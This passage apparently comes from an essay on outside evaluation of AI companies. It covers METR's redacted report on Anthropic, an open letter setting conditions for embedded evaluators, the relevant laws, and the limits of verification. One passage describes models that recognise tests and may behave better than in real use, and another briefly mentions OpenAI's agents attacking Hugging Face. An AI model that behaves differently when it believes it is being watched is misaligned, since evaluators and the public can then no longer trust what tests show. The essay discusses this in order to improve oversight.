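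METR had better terms for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could say that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Yet Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence from this report. METR had learned many more secrets than in its earlier review, which relied on a single document, so there was more to remove. Better access and publishing rights therefore don't guarantee that the public will see more of the evidence.

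METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from it, and readers have no way to check.

A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. His argument was good, because Anthropic's stated worry was that the information could help other AI developers, who need not see a confidential copy. The committee would need secure storage and expert advisers, but it could then tell the public whether the redactions hid anything alarming.

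Reuters also reported that companies had discussed having employees watch evaluators work and stopping evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. The second restriction would make leaks to rivals less likely, but it would also make companies harder to compare. METR could compare companies in the Frontier Risk Report because it had inside access to four of them.

Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it removed only confidential details and that evaluators could disclose large cuts.

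A company can influence how a report reads even without a veto. METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and had access to more than 1,000 logs while investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). They said that nothing relevant to their conclusions was missing apart from the omissions they had marked. Some of OpenAI's comments may have improved the report. Evaluators could publish the company's comments beside the final text, with any secrets removed, so that readers can judge their effect.

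### How the arrangements compare

More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. The letter sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. The company doesn't own them or do other significant business with them, and their pay doesn't depend on their findings.
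2. Each company has several evaluators with different expertise, who can say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies can make only time-limited redactions, to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
4. Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments.

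Some signatories lead or work for organisations that would get this access, including Transluce and METR, so they have an interest in the outcome. Many other signatories have no such interest, and the conditions are close to what auditors in other industries would expect.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six staff got company equipment and workspace. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which builds tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire (which studies how models work internally).

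| Arrangement | Access | Company's power over the report | Main shortfall against the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of an employee | Can require narrow redactions, but has no veto | Anthropic can end the arrangement |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Embedded, with less access than METR | Can approve reports while the evaluator is new | Accenture does other business with Anthropic |
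| Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Within a scope agreed with each evaluator | Can redact confidential details and request delays | An agreed scope may be narrower than a senior employee's access |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to meeting the letter's conditions on access. OpenAI's arrangement has more variety, because its four evaluators have different skills and could notice each other's mistakes. Accenture's arrangement is the least independent. The only pay the letter rules out is pay that depends on the findings, so Anthropic's payments to Accenture don't break the letter's conditions by themselves, but their partnership to sell Claude appears to.

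The letter doesn't say who decides whether a secret is critical. Anthropic could argue that its redactions of METR's November report met the third condition. An outside referee who had seen the full text could settle such disputes, and the companies could appoint one without waiting for a law.

### What follows from a bad finding

Currently, a bad finding mostly leads to embarrassment and sometimes to a correction. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review that found Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI automating AI research. METR published it alongside a second review that took Anthropic's planned changes into account.

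In November, METR partly disagreed with Anthropic again. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR could publish this disagreement but had no power to make Anthropic act on it.

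Laws can attach penalties to a bad finding. The Center for Democracy and Technology describes American proposals including audits of particular uses of AI, certification of models by private organisations, and approval by a government body before release. Certification would be quicker to set up, but if companies chose and paid the certifiers, it could recreate the incentives of Gujarat's old system. Government approval would give a bad finding the most force, but it would also give officials a lot of power over a technology they struggle to assess.

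California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how involved outside evaluators were in assessing a new frontier model, but doesn't require developers to use any. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A $1 million fine equals roughly eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its September 2026 rate of about $65 billion a year.

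The EU's AI Act is stronger. The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. For a company with $65 billion in revenue, the maximum would be nearly $2 billion.

Older laws against misleading investors and customers also apply to AI companies. Under the main US rule against securities fraud, a company can be liable for a false statement or a half-truth that matters to investors. But the Supreme Court decided in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that silence alone doesn't violate the part of the rule that covers misleading statements. So a company might avoid liability if it shows investors six good benchmark results and omits four bad ones, but probably not if it adds that "our model leads on every standard benchmark." The rules are stricter for documents used to sell new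 shares, because investors can also sue if the company leaves out facts the law required it to include.

Advertisers in the United States must have evidence for factual claims before they make them. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, when independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general writing. Such cases are easiest to bring when a claim contains a number that others can test. A slogan like "the world's most intelligent" model is probably too vague to support one.

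Independent verification would make these laws more useful, since an evaluator's report can show what a company knew and when. But verification could also make companies more cautious about what they put in writing or let evaluators see. A law requiring companies to disclose certain facts would prevent some of this, because they couldn't avoid liability by saying nothing.

### Which claims verification could settle

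| Claim | What an evaluator with full access could establish | What might remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The model scored 74% on a benchmark | The version, settings and number of attempts | Whether the benchmark measures anything useful |
| The model leads on these benchmarks | Which other results the company had | Whether rivals' models ran at their best |
| The AI made a discovery alone | The prompts, logs and earlier failures | Whether somebody else already knew |
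| The model is safe to release | Whether the company did the tests it described | Dangers that nobody tested for |
| AI will do a certain job within a year | What evidence the company has | Whether it will happen |

Evaluators could easily check whether the model a company tested is the same as its product. Meta's customised version of Llama 4 and OpenAI's more expensive version of o3 misled people because outsiders couldn't make that comparison. An evaluator inside the company could compare the model files and settings before launch and publish the result in one sentence.

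Checking for unpublished results would be even more valuable. In the earlier example of four winning charts, an evaluator who confirmed that the company had chosen the benchmarks at random would raise a reader's confidence from 62% to 90%, without anyone rerunning a test. Companies seldom invent scores, so evaluators with limited time will often learn more from the list of unpublished results than from rerunning the published tests.

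They don't need to read everything. Suppose a company ran 40 tests and left four of them out of the list it gave the evaluator. If the evaluator draws ten runs at random from the company's computer records and compares them with the list, the chance of finding at least one missing test is

1 − C(36,10) ÷ C(40,10)

or about 70%. With 20 runs, the chance is about 95%. This works only if the records are complete and the evaluator chooses the sample, so access to records matters more than the number of documents a company hands over.

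Verifying a score doesn't make up for a poor test. Even if an evaluator had confirmed OpenAI's virology scores for o3 and o1, readers would still have missed the improvement that appeared in the harder format. To reveal it, the evaluator would also have had to question the choice of test.

Models that recognise a test are a harder problem, because they may behave better than they would in real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Stronger models have come out since and are probably better at this. Evaluators with internal access can at least read a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, and compare its behaviour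 in tests with logs of its real work.

Verification also does little for the public if the findings stay confidential, though it can still help a company's board or a government that reads the full report. A reporter who knows only that an evaluation took place should not treat that as confirmation of the company's claims.

### Cost, delay, security and false reassurance

Evaluation is expensive and takes up the time of a company's own researchers, but this is a weak objection for the largest companies. Spending $1 billion in a single year would use about 1.5% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its September rate. Smaller developers could struggle to pay for embedded teams, and a rule that applied to everyone might protect the leading companies from competition. A sensible rule would require full access only at companies with the most capable models, and ask others for cheaper checks, such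 as a complete list of tests.

A check just before launch can also delay a useful product, and a company that waits two weeks may launch after a rival that didn't wait. Evaluators already inside the company can work while it trains the model, and periodic assessments don't have to hold up any particular launch. Some delay is still worthwhile, because an evaluation can prevent harm from a release only if it can postpone that release.

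The security objection is stronger. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026, and that in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but considers both incidents near-misses. An evaluator that holds secrets from several AI companies is an attractive target. Having evaluators work on company equipment, as METR's team does at Anthropic, keeps most of the secrets inside the company. But it also lets the company see what the evaluators are looking at, so the evaluators need a private way to talk to each other and to employees who want to raise concerns.

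The last objection is that evaluation may reassure people too much. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden problem, and an evaluator would find and report such a problem 60% of the time. After a clean report, the chance of a problem is

(0.1 × 0.4) ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9)

or about 4%. If the evaluator keeps quiet about half of the problems it finds, a clean report lowers the chance only to about 7%. Someone who treated either report as proof of safety would be wrong, but so would someone who ignored the first one, since it more than halved the risk. Evaluators can help readers avoid both mistakes by saying in every report what they didn't examine and how likely they think they were to notice a serious problem.
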